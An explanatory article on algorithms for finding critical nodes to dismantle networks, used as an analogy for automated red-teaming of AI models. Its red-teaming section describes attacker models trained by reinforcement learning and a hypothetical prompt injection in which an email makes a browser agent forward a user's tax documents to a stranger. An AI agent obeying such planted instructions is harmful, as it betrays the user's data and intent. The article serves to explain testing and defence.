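# Learned attackers and hand-made stress tests: what searching for critical nodes in networks shows about automated red-teaming of AI

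## What is a critical node, what is a red team, and why compare them?

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before someone else does. Companies that build AI systems use it to look for inputs that make a model leak private data, disobey its user or help with something harmful. Network scientists do a simpler version of this. They look for the critical nodes in a power grid, a computer network or a web of human contacts, which are the few members whose loss would break the network apart.

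In both fields, testers have a limited budget of time, money or computing, and they can use it in two broad ways. They can run attacks that people have written, such as the rule "remove the best-connected node first" or a stored list of prompts that fooled earlier models. Or they can train a model to search for attacks nobody has written down. On a network, researchers can compare fairly cleanly which approach finds the worse failures, because they can count the damage. The answer matters more for AI systems but is much harder to measure there, which is the reason for studying the two fields together.

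### Nodes, links and damage

A network (mathematicians say "graph") consists of nodes and links that join pairs of nodes. The nodes might be people, routers or proteins. Two nodes are connected if some path of links leads from one to the other, and a component is a set of nodes that are all connected to one another and to nothing else. Removing a node also removes its links. In practice, removing a node can mean vaccinating a person, arresting a suspect or shutting down a server (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2024, *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*).

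The usual measure of damage is the size of the largest component, the biggest set of nodes still connected to one another, as a share of the original network. The rationale is that a system must stay connected to work at all. This is a crude proxy, but anyone with the same network and the same list of removals will get the same number.

*NetBreaker* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers 30 attack methods and 185 real networks, turns this into two scores. Each attack runs until the largest component holds no more than 10% of the original nodes, rounded up to a whole node. If the network starts with N nodes and the attack takes K removals, the first score, the removal fraction, is K/N, and a lower fraction means a more efficient attack. The second score is the area under the curve, which is roughly the sum of L(1) through L(K) divided by N, where L(k) is the largest component's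 share of the original nodes after k removals. (The benchmark uses Simpson's rule, a standard formula for areas, instead of the plain sum.) Two attacks that need the same number of removals can have very different areas, because one may break the network early while the other leaves it almost whole until the last few steps. The benchmark also records coverage, the share of networks on which a method finishes within the time and memory allowed.

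The 10% target is one of several in use. Artime and colleagues list published targets of 1%, 10%, 18% and 80% of the original size, and point out that the right one depends on the system and on what the attacker wants.

### Two problems that are easy to confuse

Network dismantling, as defined in *Network dismantling* (Braunstein, Dall'Asta and colleagues, 2016), is the problem of finding the fewest nodes whose removal leaves no component larger than a fixed size C.

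The critical-node problem usually fixes the number of nodes the attacker may remove. *An Incremental Evaluation Mechanism for the Critical Node Problem* (2019) defines the task as removing K nodes so that as few connected pairs as possible remain. A component of c nodes contains c(c − 1)/2 connected pairs, and the score is the sum over all remaining components, whereas dismantling is scored only on the largest.

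The most critical node can differ between the two goals. *Objective Transfer in Single-Node Network Criticality* (Uğurlu, 2026) gives an example with nine nodes. A centre node links to two hubs, and each hub links to three outer nodes that have no other links. At the start, all 36 pairs of nodes are connected.

| Node removed | Pieces left | Largest piece | Connected pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|
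| Centre | 4 + 4 | 4 | 12 |
| One hub | 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 5 | 10 |

An attacker who can remove only one node takes the centre to shrink the largest component, or a hub to disconnect pairs of nodes. Uğurlu used a computer to check every connected network of up to ten nodes and found that nine is the smallest size at which the two goals can have no best node in common. This happens in only 129 of the 261,080 connected networks with nine nodes.

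For two common goals, the loss from pursuing the wrong one is also limited. Uğurlu proves that the node that disconnects the most pairs always does at least 2 − √2, or about 59%, of the greatest possible damage to the largest component. The node that does the most damage to the largest component always disconnects at least two-thirds of the greatest possible number of pairs. But the best node for a third common goal, splitting the network into as many pieces as possible, can be nearly worthless for the other two. So a tester has to decide what counts as damage before starting the search, and a method that looks weak may only have been pursuing a different goal.

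The nine-node network also shows why dismantling is hard. The best pair of nodes to remove does not include the best single node, the centre. An attacker with two removals can take both hubs and leave only single nodes. An attacker that takes the centre first still faces a piece of four nodes after its second removal, and needs a third to break it up. The removal fractions are 2/9 and 3/9, and with plain sums the areas are about 0.07 and 0.11. Braunstein and colleagues studied many near-optimal sets on large networks and reached the same conclusion. They found that a good set works as a whole, so an attacker cannot assemble one by picking the nodes that do best on their own.

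### What "NP-hard" means for a tester

Trying every set of nodes is impractical even for a small network. Artime and colleagues note that a network of 50 nodes has 2^50 possible sets, or about 10^15.

Dismantling and the critical-node problem are both NP-hard, which means in practice that nobody knows a method that finds the best set quickly on every large network. More formally, no exact method runs in polynomial time (time bounded by some fixed power of the network's size) unless P = NP, as *Finding Critical Nodes in Interdependent Networks with SAT and ILP Solvers* (2022) states for a closely related problem. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, compare it to a Sudoku, which takes seconds to check and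 much longer to fill in. The question was still open in late November 2026. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no; Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence at 96%.

A related belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was roughly that a standard NP-hard problem about logical formulas needs time that grows exponentially with the formula's size. AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in 2026, but testers can't use the result. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out that OpenAI's new algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold.

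NP-hardness describes the worst case, and the problem can be much easier on particular networks. On trees, which are connected networks without loops, the basic critical-node problem can be solved exactly and quickly. *Complexity of the Multilevel Critical Node Problem* (2020) notes that it stays hard on some other restricted types, including bipartite networks, where the nodes fall into two groups and links run only between the groups. Approximate methods can also come very close to the best possible result. On one kind of random network, Braunstein and colleagues needed to remove 17.8% of the nodes, compared with an optimum they estimated from theory at about 17.5%.

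A tester can quickly check how much damage a given set of removals does, but on a large network it is usually infeasible to prove that no smaller set would do as much. "The worst failure" therefore nearly always means the worst found so far, and the practical way to judge a method is to run it against others on the same targets.

### Red-teaming an AI system

Testers of AI models are in a similar position, but they work with text instead of nodes. A human red-teamer writes a prompt, reads the reply and tries again. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) presents an attacker model that the company trained to do this automatically. According to the paper, OpenAI automated the work because human exercises take a long time to design and run and cannot supply enough attacks, or varied enough ones, to train a more robust model.

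Many of these attacks are prompt injections. The attacker places text in something an AI reads, such as an email, a web page or a file, to make the AI follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a hypothetical case in which a user asks a browser agent (an AI that operates a web browser) to summarise unread mail. One message contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to a stranger, and the agent does so.

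The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the attacker reaches its goal. The two rates can differ widely. If a tester makes ten attempts at each of ten scenarios and succeeds exactly once in each, the success rate is 10% by attempt and 100% by scenario.

Red-teaming also needs a way to decide whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call whatever makes this decision the judge. It may be a person, a program that looks for certain words or another AI model, and its decisions are often a poor proxy for what the tester cares about. They argue that many published comparisons of success rates are not like for like, because the studies count attempts differently or measure success badly. They give an extreme, invented example of a test that counts a reply as unsafe if it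 contains the word "hibiscus", which would be perfectly precise but would not measure safety. Networks avoid most of this problem because the size of a component can be counted directly.

### How an attacker learns

The learned attackers most relevant here are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The state is the situation the attacker faces, which in node removal is the network that remains. An action is a move, here the removal of one node. The reward is a number the attacker receives after each action, such as the number of nodes the largest component has just lost. The policy is the attacker's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts it to collect as much total reward as possible over a whole attack.

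Maximising the total reward is different from taking the move with the highest immediate reward each time. In the nine-node network, removing the centre earns a reward of 5, because the largest component falls from nine nodes to four, and the next removal earns nothing. Removing a hub earns only 4, but removing the other hub then earns 4 more, for a total of 8 instead of 5. An attacker trained on enough small networks may learn to remove a hub first, without being given any rule about hubs or centres.

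The rule "remove the best-connected node" is also a policy, because it turns a state into an action. A person wrote it after thinking about networks, whereas a learned attacker's policy comes from rewards in training and may be hard to put into words.

The same scheme works on AI systems, with messages as actions and a reward when the target does what the attacker wants. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning for its browser attacks partly because the reward is rare and comes late. An injection may have to steer the agent through dozens of steps before it is clear whether the attack worked.

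### Two meanings of "adaptive", and three kinds of target

Writers on both subjects use the word "adaptive", but not always in the same sense. In network dismantling it usually describes the attacker. A static attack scores all the nodes once and removes them in that order, while an adaptive attack rescores the remaining nodes after each removal. In the nine-node network, a static ranking by number of links puts the centre third, with two links, but it has none left once the hubs are removed. OpenAI uses the word in a similar way, for human attackers who try something, watch the outcome and adjust.

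Elsewhere "adaptive" describes the target, as when Artime and colleagues discuss how networks can adapt their responses to damage. Whether the attacker adapts is independent of whether the target does. An attacker can recalculate after every move against a network that never changes, and a tester can run a fixed list of attacks against a system that changes its defenses in response. It is clearer to say that an attacker recalculates, and to sort targets by when they change.

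A passive target does not react. The networks in *NetBreaker* are passive because nothing happens in them between one removal and the next. A finished language model is also passive, as long as its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and safeguards stay fixed and each attempt opens a new conversation. The model replies to each attempt, but the fiftieth attempt is made on the same system as the first.

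A responsive target changes during the attack. An operator may restore broken links, or a company may block an account after a run of suspicious prompts. The target's response can also make the damage worse. When part of a power grid fails, its load shifts to other parts and may overload them, so a small loss can spread into a blackout. The attacker therefore has to consider timing, and a removal order planned in advance can fail partway through.

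A retrained target changes between attacks because its owner trains it on earlier ones. OpenAI does this with its browser agent. When the automated attacker finds a new kind of injection, the company trains the agent to ignore it and gives users the updated agent. Self-play trains attacker and defender at the same time. GPT-Red's training rewarded the attacker for causing a genuine failure, and rewarded a varied group of defender models for resisting the attack while still completing their original tasks. An attack on a retrained target tends to become less effective once the owner knows about it, so a high score on last year's attacks may show only that the model has trained on them.

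## How do hand-made methods choose which nodes to remove?

Yang and colleagues tested 30 attack methods in *NetBreaker*, 18 of which are hand-made. One of these is a control that removes nodes in random order. The others range from rules that fit in a sentence to algorithms that physicists adapted from the study of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets.

A network of eleven nodes is enough to show how much the choice of method matters. Ten of the nodes form two groups of five, and each node is linked to the other four in its group. The eleventh node, the connector, joins the groups through a single link to one node in each. The gates are the two nodes linked to the connector.

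### Counting links and shortest paths

The simplest rule is to remove the node with the highest degree, meaning the most links. In the eleven-node network, that node is a gate, which has five links, four to its own group and one to the connector. Removing it separates its four group-mates from the connector and the other group, so the largest component still has 6 of the 11 nodes.

Betweenness measures how many of the shortest paths between other nodes run through a given node. All 25 shortest paths from one group to the other pass through the connector. A gate lies on 24 shortest paths, which run from its four group-mates to the six nodes outside the group. The connector therefore has the highest betweenness, by a narrow margin, so a method that uses this measure removes it first, although it has only two links and every other node has at least four. Removing it leaves two separate groups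 of five.

PageRank, which Google's founders designed to rank web pages, scores a node by how often a random walker visits it. The walker usually follows a link and occasionally jumps to a random node. With the usual 15% chance of a jump, a gate scores 0.113, an ordinary group member 0.090 and the connector only 0.052. When links have no direction, the walker spends more time at nodes with more links, so PageRank often ranks nodes much as degree does.

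Recomputing the scores after every removal matters most for betweenness. Once the connector is gone, a gate's betweenness drops from 24 to zero, because its group-mates are all directly linked to one another. Its degree drops only from five to four. A static betweenness list would still place both gates at the top.

Wandelt, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative analysis of approaches to network-dismantling*, suggest that this is why static betweenness did worse than plain degree in their tests, while recomputed betweenness was usually the strongest of the 13 methods they compared. Some researchers compromise by recomputing at intervals instead of at every step. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Network Topology Evaluation and Dismantling*, note that papers rarely report the interval, which makes their results hard to reproduce.

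### Collective Influence

Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, started from percolation theory, which studies how a network breaks up as it loses nodes, and in particular when its giant component disappears. A giant component is a connected part of the network that holds a sizeable share of all the nodes. Centrality rules score nodes without any theory of when a network breaks up.

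The argument uses walks that never go straight back along the link they have just followed. In a well-connected network, the number of such walks grows quickly with their length. The growth factor per step, λ, is formally the largest eigenvalue of the network's "non-backtracking matrix". On large random networks, the giant component disappears once λ has fallen to 1, so the best attack brings λ down to 1 with the fewest removals.

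Morone and Makse approximate that attack by giving each node a score, its Collective Influence:

CI(i) = (kᵢ − 1) × Σ (kⱼ − 1)

Here kᵢ is the number of links of node i, and the sum runs over every node j exactly ℓ steps away. The attacker chooses the radius ℓ. The formula subtracts 1 from each node's number of links because a walk that arrives at a node with k links has k − 1 ways to continue without turning back. The algorithm removes the node with the highest score, updates the scores of the nodes around it and repeats until the giant component is gone. With a radius of zero, the method reduces to ranking nodes by degree.

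In the eleven-node network, the choice depends on the radius. With a radius of 2, the connector scores (2 − 1) × 8 × (4 − 1) = 24, because eight group members lie two steps away and each has four links. A gate scores (5 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 16, because the other gate is the only node two steps away from it. Collective Influence therefore ranks the connector first. With a radius of 1, a gate scores 52 and the connector scores 8. With a radius of 3, a gate scores 48 and the connector scores 0, because no node is three steps from the connector.

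In theory, a larger radius gives a better approximation, but this assumes a large random network that looks like a tree around each node. The two groups here consist almost entirely of short loops.

Morone and Makse highlighted what they called weak nodes, which have few links but are surrounded by hubs. They argued that such nodes can matter more than a hub at the edge of the network. Braunstein and colleagues tested this claim on a random network in which nodes had six links on average. Their algorithm usually removed about 460 nodes with four links or fewer. When they barred it from removing any such nodes, the total number it had to remove rose by only about 50, or 0.2%. On that kind of network, other nodes can replace the weak ones. A particular network may still have a weak node that no other node can replace, as the connector shows.

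### Cutting the loops first

A more successful approach is to remove nodes until the network has no loops. Only trees remain, and an attacker can break them up by removing few additional nodes. Braunstein and colleagues cite a proof that an attacker can cut any collection of trees into pieces of at most C nodes by removing no more than one node in every C + 1. For pieces of at most 1,000 nodes, that is less than 0.1% of the network.

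The reverse also holds on many random networks. Short loops are rare in these networks, so an attack that leaves only small pieces also destroys nearly all the loops. On large random networks without extreme hubs, breaking every loop takes almost exactly as many removals as breaking the network apart.

CoreHD is the simplest method built on this idea. It works on the 2-core, which is what remains after repeatedly deleting every node with fewer than two links. Zdeborová, Zhang and Zhou (2016), in *Fast and simple decycling and dismantling of networks*, give these steps:

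1. Find the 2-core, and count each node's links inside it.
2. Remove the node with the most links there, choosing at random if several tie.
3. Update the 2-core and go back to step 2, until the 2-core is empty and no loops remain.
4. Break up the remaining trees, each time removing the node whose loss shrinks the largest component most.

Restricting removals to the 2-core avoids the common waste of removing hubs whose many links all lead into dead-end branches. An ordinary degree attack removes these hubs early, although they lie on no loop and removing them only trims the edge of the network. Collective Influence can also remove them early.

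Zdeborová and colleagues also ran Collective Influence inside the 2-core to see whether a better score would help further. This version did much better than ordinary Collective Influence, but no better than CoreHD, which counts links inside the 2-core. On random networks with an average of four links per node, for example, it removed 22.5% of the nodes and CoreHD removed 22.3%. Most of the improvement evidently came from ignoring the dead ends.

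CoreHD still picks nodes greedily, one at a time. Two slower algorithms, belief-propagation decimation (BPD) and Min-Sum, are designed to account for the removals' combined effect. In both, each node repeatedly sends each neighbour numbers calculated from those its other neighbours have sent it. After enough rounds, every node has received information from distant parts of the network.

BPD uses probabilities as messages to estimate how likely each node is to belong to a small set of nodes whose removal breaks every loop, called a feedback vertex set. It removes the most likely nodes, recalculates on the remaining network and repeats until no loops are left. Zhang and Wang (2022), in *Dismantling Complex Networks by a Neural Model Trained from Tiny Networks*, describe BPD as an application of spin-glass theory to the feedback vertex set problem.

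Min-Sum, the algorithm of Braunstein and colleagues, passes costs instead of probabilities. It relies on a neat way of checking for loops:

- Every node that the attacker removes gets the time 0.
- The other nodes then drop out in rounds, as in the construction of the 2-core. A node drops out one round after all but one of its neighbours have gone, so its time is 1 plus the second-largest time among its neighbours.
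- A node on a surviving loop never drops out, so its time is infinite.

The task is now to assign time 0 to as few nodes as possible while keeping every other time finite. The rule about times involves only each node and its neighbours, whereas checking for loops involves the whole network. A message in Min-Sum gives the fewest removals needed to clear the part of the network behind a neighbour, for each possible time. The calculation is exact on a tree and approximate on other networks, where it works best when short loops are rare.

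These refinements reduce the number of nodes that must be removed from random networks. Zdeborová and colleagues attacked a random network with 50,000 nodes and an average of 3.5 links per node until no component held more than 1% of the nodes. Recomputed degree had to remove 22.3% of the nodes, Collective Influence 20.1%, CoreHD 18.5% and BPD 17.8%. BPD's share was about the same as the near-optimal share that Min-Sum needed on a similar network.

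Braunstein and colleagues concluded that a good set works as a whole, based partly on running Min-Sum 1,000 times on one random network, with tiny random differences to break ties. The sets differed in size by at most 40 nodes, but pairs of sets shared only 82% of their nodes on average. When the researchers removed the nodes that appeared most often across the runs, they had to remove 20.1% of the network, compared with 17.8% for a single run.

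CoreHD is simple enough that mathematicians have analysed its average behaviour on random networks. *Collective-Influence-Guided Feedback-Vertex-Set Selection for Network Dismantling* (2026) points out that such results describe a whole family of networks and don't show how well CoreHD will do on a particular real one.

### Putting nodes back

Real networks often have many short loops, which make loop-cutting methods remove far more nodes than necessary. The eleven-node network is an extreme example. Removing the connector is enough to leave no component larger than five nodes. But a fully linked group of five contains loops until only two of its nodes are left, so a method that destroys every loop has to remove three nodes from each group, or six in total.

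The remedy is reinsertion, in which the algorithm puts back removed nodes after the attack has reached its target, as long as the largest component stays within the size limit. Braunstein and colleagues' version always restores the node that would end up in the smallest component, and stops when putting back any other node would exceed the limit.

This rule puts back four of the six nodes that CoreHD removed. The remaining attack takes two nodes, still one more than necessary. CoreHD removes a gate first and never removes the connector, which becomes a dead end once the gate is gone. Reinsertion can't correct that first choice because it can only put back nodes that the attack has already removed.

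Reinsertion can greatly reduce the number of removals on real networks. Braunstein and colleagues tested it on a Twitter network of 532,000 nodes, with a limit of 1,000 nodes per component. It reduced removals by 32% for Collective Influence and by 20% for Min-Sum, which ended up removing only 3.4% of the network. On random networks with few short loops, almost no nodes could be put back. The researchers acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why reinsertion works as well as it does on real networks.

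Another version, in *Collective Influence Algorithm to find influencers via optimal percolation* (Morone, Min and colleagues, 2016), restores the node that would join the fewest separate components, whatever their sizes.

Almost any attack can use reinsertion as a final step, so comparing a method that has it with one that doesn't may be a poor test of how well either chooses nodes. Reinsertion can also improve one score at the expense of another. For Generalized Network Dismantling, the next method, it lowered the median removal fraction in *NetBreaker* from 14.7% to 11.7% but raised the median area under the curve from 0.071 to 0.101. The attack reached its target with fewer removals but left more of the network connected along the way.

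### Cheap cuts and reversed growth

Generalized Network Dismantling (GND) looks for a place where the network is easy to cut in two. Its designers intended it for attacks in which some nodes are harder to remove than others, but it also works when all nodes are equally hard to remove. Hu and colleagues describe the procedure for that case.

The method gives each node i in the largest component a number xᵢ. These numbers, together called the Fiedler vector, minimize the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all links, under the conditions that they add up to zero and their squares add up to one. Linked nodes therefore tend to get similar numbers, and splitting the nodes into those with positive numbers and those with negative numbers usually gives two large groups with few links between them.

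GND then searches for a small set of nodes, called a vertex cover, that touches every link between the two groups. Removing these nodes separates the groups, and GND repeats the process on the pieces. According to Hu and colleagues, studies that varied the two steps have consistently found that a good cover matters more than a good split.

In the eleven-node network, the split crosses only the link between the connector and a gate. Removing either node cuts that link. With equal removal costs, the rule does not favour the connector, although removing the gate leaves a component of six nodes instead of five. Ensemble-GND repeats the whole procedure with different random starts, so the result depends less on any one split.

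Explosive Immunization starts with every node removed and adds nodes back one at a time, choosing them to delay the appearance of a giant component as long as possible. The attack then removes nodes in the reverse order, beginning with those added last, which tend to be the ones that join the large pieces together.

The name comes from explosive percolation, a kind of network growth in which the rule for adding links favours small mergers. As Artime and colleagues explain, such rules can delay the giant component for a long time, after which it forms very abruptly. The same process in reverse describes a network that collapses after a few well-chosen removals. The method is therefore well suited to limiting the area under the curve, and it ranked first on that measure in *NetBreaker*.

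### What each method costs to run

The table shows how running time grows on sparse networks, where the average number of links per node stays low. N is the number of nodes, M the number of links and T a fixed setting. The rates for the theory-based methods come from Artime and colleagues, those for degree and PageRank from Hu and colleagues, and those for betweenness from Wandelt and colleagues. The last column shows what each rate implies when a network grows from one million to ten million nodes.

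| Method | Running time grows as | Increase for ten times the nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, PageRank | N log N | about 12 times |
| Betweenness, computed once | N × M | 100 times |
| Betweenness, recomputed | about N³ | 1,000 times |
| Collective Influence | N log N | about 12 times |
| CoreHD | N | 10 times |
| BPD | M × T | 10 times |
| Min-Sum | M × T + N(log N + T) | 10 to 12 times |
| GND | N × (log N)², or slightly faster | about 14 times or more |
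| Explosive Immunization | N log N | about 12 times |

Recomputed betweenness is the clear exception. It is one of the oldest and strongest methods, but it did not finish on any of the networks in *NetBreaker* with more than 100,000 nodes. For larger networks, Wandelt and colleagues recommend estimating betweenness from a sample of paths, which takes less computation.

Collective Influence would be slow too if it recalculated every score after each removal. Morone and colleagues avoid this by updating only the nodes within ℓ + 1 steps of the removed one, since no other scores change. They also store the scores in a heap, a data structure that keeps the highest value on top without sorting the rest. With the radius ℓ set to 2, their program processed a random network of 200 million nodes in under two and a half hours.

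That speed depends on the network. Even a small radius around a large hub covers much of the network, and Wandelt and colleagues found that Collective Influence became inefficient in such cases. For an internet network with 1.7 million nodes, Zdeborová and colleagues list running times of about five and a half hours for Collective Influence, 71 minutes for BPD and 36 seconds for CoreHD.

Published times can also depend heavily on how researchers run a competing method. Morone and colleagues estimated that BPD would need more than 3,000 years for 200 million nodes, assuming its running time grows as N² log N. Zdeborová and colleagues report 23.5 hours for a random network of that size. Much of the difference probably comes from batching, since their run removed 0.1% of the nodes between recalculations. CoreHD took 64 minutes on the same kind of network while removing nodes one at a time, and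 it removed only slightly more of them (14.1%, compared with 13.6% for BPD).

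## How does a reinforcement-learning agent learn to dismantle a network?

Of the twelve learning-based methods that Yang and colleagues tested, only FINDER (2020) and MIND (2025) use reinforcement learning. Both train on small artificial networks, at first removing nodes at random. What they learn depends on which score their designers reward, and this choice matters even on a very small network.

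### A line of seven nodes

Suppose a network has seven nodes in a row, numbered 1 to 7, each linked to the next. An attacker that always does the most immediate damage removes node 4, which leaves two pieces of three nodes. Its second removal can break up only one of them, so the largest piece still has three nodes. An attacker that plans ahead removes node 3, which leaves a piece of four nodes, and then node 5, after which no piece has more than two. If the goal is to leave no piece larger than two nodes, planning ahead saves a removal, as it did in the nine-node network.

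The first attacker can do better on the area under the curve. If it takes the middle node first and then nodes 2 and 6, the largest pieces have 3, 3 and 1 nodes, which add up to 7. Starting with nodes 3 and 5 gives 4, 2 and 2, which add up to 8, whichever node is third. The table shows the best total an attacker can get after each possible first move.

| First node removed | Largest piece straight after | Removals needed to leave no piece above 2 | Lowest possible sum of largest pieces until no node is left |
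|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 6 | 3 | 14 |
| 2 or 6 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 or 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| 4 (middle) | 3 | 3 | 10 |

Which attack scores better on the curve also depends on where the curve ends. If it ends at the target, as in *NetBreaker*, and the target is two nodes, the attack on nodes 3 and 5 scores 4 + 2 = 6 and beats the middle-first attack on both scores.

Taking the best-looking node each time also doesn't guarantee how close the result will be to the best possible. In many selection problems, each extra pick adds less than it would have added earlier, so a greedy method like this is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. Hu and colleagues point out that dismantling lacks this property, because a removal can do more damage after other removals. On the line, removing node 6 straight after node 4 leaves the largest piece at three nodes,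 but removing it after nodes 4 and 2 cuts the largest piece from three nodes to one.

### Choosing the reward

Rewarding the agent for each node lost from the largest component works if the agent has a fixed number of removals. But if it continues until no node is left, these rewards add up to the size of the network, whatever order it removes the nodes in. On the line the total is always 7, so the agent earns no more by breaking up the network sooner.

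FINDER and MIND are therefore trained on the area under the curve. In *Learning Network Dismantling without Handcrafted Inputs* (Tian, Ferraro and colleagues, 2025), the MIND agent receives a reward after each removal equal to minus the largest component's share of the original nodes. On the line, the middle-first attack earns −3/7, −3/7 and −1/7 over three removals, a total of −1, compared with −8/7 for the attack on nodes 3 and 5. An agent that maximises this reward should learn to take the middle node first, even if its user only wants every remaining piece to have at most two nodes.

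FINDER's designers trained four agents with the same architecture, changing only the reward. Two agents learn to shrink the network's largest component and two learn to disconnect pairs of nodes. One agent of each kind also accounts for the cost of removing nodes.

Zeng, Fan and Chen (2023), in *Leveraging Minimum Nodes for Optimum Key Player Identification in Complex Networks*, trained a later agent, MiniKey, with a reward changed to favour shorter attacks. MiniKey's removal lists were shorter than FINDER's on all six real networks they tested, but its area under the curve was larger on three of them. On a network of Enron emails, for example, the list shrank from 49% to 46% of the nodes, while the area grew from 0.043 to 0.051.

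### How FINDER scores a node

FINDER has to score the nodes of networks of any size and shape, so it uses a graph neural network. The graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers, called an embedding, and updates the lists in rounds. In each round, it combines a node's numbers with those of its neighbours, using weights that training adjusts, so information travels one link per round.

A toy version shows how position can emerge from this. Give every node on the line the number 1, and in each round replace it with the sum of its neighbours' numbers:

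| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Round 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Round 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Round 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

After one round, the numbers distinguish only the end nodes from the others. After three, they also distinguish the middle node, although the calculation has no explicit rule for finding it.

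FINDER sets each node's initial values from features such as its degree or removal cost, so the nodes don't all start out identical. It also adds a virtual node linked to all the others, whose embedding summarises the whole remaining network. A second neural network then combines each node's embedding with this summary to produce a single number, the node's Q-value.

A node's Q-value is a prediction of the total reward the agent will collect if it removes that node now and plays well afterwards. With MIND's penalty as the reward, the correct Q-values on the line would be −10/7 for the middle node, −11/7 for nodes 3 and 5, and −2 for the end nodes. These are the sums in the last column of the first table, divided by −7. If the predictions are good, the agent can plan ahead by removing the node with the highest Q-value, without simulating the rest of the attack.

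Nobody gives the agent the correct totals, so Q-learning uses the agent's own later predictions. Suppose the agent removes nodes 4 and 2 and receives −3/7 each time. A two-step update adds these rewards to the highest Q-value the agent currently predicts for the remaining network, then moves the Q-value of "remove node 4" towards that sum. If the later prediction is correct, at −4/7, the sum is −10/7, which is also correct. Early in training the later predictions are mostly wrong, but those near the end of an attack are easy to learn, and updates based on them make the earlier predictions more accurate.

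FINDER adds up several rewards before it relies on a prediction. *Deep-learning-aided dismantling of interdependent networks* (2026) uses the same technique for networks that depend on one another, explaining that a removal's effect may appear only later. On the line, for example, removing node 2 after node 4 seems to gain nothing until node 6 is removed too.

### Training on small networks, attacking large ones

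FINDER trained on 200,000 random networks of 30 to 50 nodes. During training, it usually removed the node with the highest Q-value but sometimes picked one at random, since otherwise it might never have discovered a better move. Its moves were all random at first, but the random share fell to 5% over the first 10,000 attacks. It stored its 50,000 most recent experiences and learned from random samples of them. A second training objective pushed the embeddings to preserve information about which nodes were linked.

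The designers compared three standard models for generating random networks. FINDER did best when the training and test networks came from the same model. For real networks, it did best when trained on networks from the Barabási–Albert model, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. This produces a few large hubs, as in most of the real networks the designers studied.

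In training, FINDER rescores the network after every removal. That would be slow on a network with millions of nodes, so there it removes the top 1% of nodes in one batch before rescoring. On a million-node network, the first batch contains 10,000 nodes. The designers found that batches of up to 1% made practically no difference to the results.

### MIND starts with identical nodes

Tian and colleagues object to hand-made input features such as degree because they take time to calculate on large networks and may bias the agent towards rules that people already use. MIND therefore sets every node's input features to one and derives everything else from the links.

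Standard graph networks with attention cannot do this. Attention gives some of a node's neighbours more weight than others, but the usual version scales the weights to add up to 1. Each node's new number is then a weighted average of its neighbours' numbers, so if all the numbers start out the same, as in the toy example where every node starts at 1, they never change.

MIND drops the scaling. Each weight is a separate number between 0 and 1, so a node with many neighbours can collect a larger total than a node with few. Over several rounds, the numbers around hubs could grow far too large. To prevent this, MIND runs four sets of embeddings, called heads, in parallel and uses all four to calculate the weights in each. One head can track something like a node's degree, and the others can use it to limit their own totals.

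MIND also uses the embeddings from all six of its rounds, whereas many graph networks use only those from the last. Repeated mixing tends to make the nodes' embeddings alike, so the early rounds preserve local detail that the later ones lose. How quickly a node's embedding settles also gives information about how central it is, because central nodes receive information from the whole network sooner.

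In theory, this design can recover sophisticated measures. Tian and colleagues show that two heads are enough to approximate the Fiedler vector, which Generalized Network Dismantling uses to find a low-weight cut. But they assume many rounds of mixing, and they show only what the design could represent. A trained MIND with six rounds may do something else.

They also tested the two design choices by removing each in turn and training every version five times. Removing either one made the agent worse on 20 small artificial networks. The evidence of a benefit is strong for the new attention mechanism (p = 0.0008) and much weaker for keeping all the rounds (p = 0.045). As expected, a version with standard attention failed to learn at all.

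MIND also differs from FINDER in its training, which uses an actor-critic method. The actor gives each node a probability of being removed next, and the critic predicts the total reward that would follow, much as FINDER's Q-values do. The critic learns from the rewards, and the actor learns to give higher probabilities to nodes with high predicted rewards. MIND has two critics and uses the lower of their predictions, a common guard against overestimating rewards. The actor also gets a bonus for varied choices, to keep it from settling on one strategy too early.

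The agent trained for 8 million steps on 10,000 artificial networks of 100 to 200 nodes each. Tian and colleagues call these steps "episodes" in their main text, which would mean whole attacks, but in their algorithm and settings each step is the removal of one node.

### How much depends on the training networks

Methods for generating random networks produce characteristic patterns, and an agent may learn those patterns instead of anything general. Tian and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by rewiring the training networks. Their procedure picks two links, such as A–B and C–D, and replaces them with A–D and C–B. This changes which nodes are linked while keeping each node's number of links the same.

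The procedure can make well-connected nodes link mostly to one another, or mostly to poorly connected ones, by accepting only swaps that move the network in the chosen direction. It can also raise or lower the network's modularity, which is how clearly the network divides into groups with few links between them. It rejects any swap that would disconnect the network.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained the same model on the same networks without the rewiring. Training on the rewired networks gave better results overall on real networks, with the largest improvements on highly modular ones. It cut the area under the curve by more than 80% on a Californian road network with 21,048 nodes, and by 40% on a Twitter network whose hubs link almost entirely to nodes with few links.

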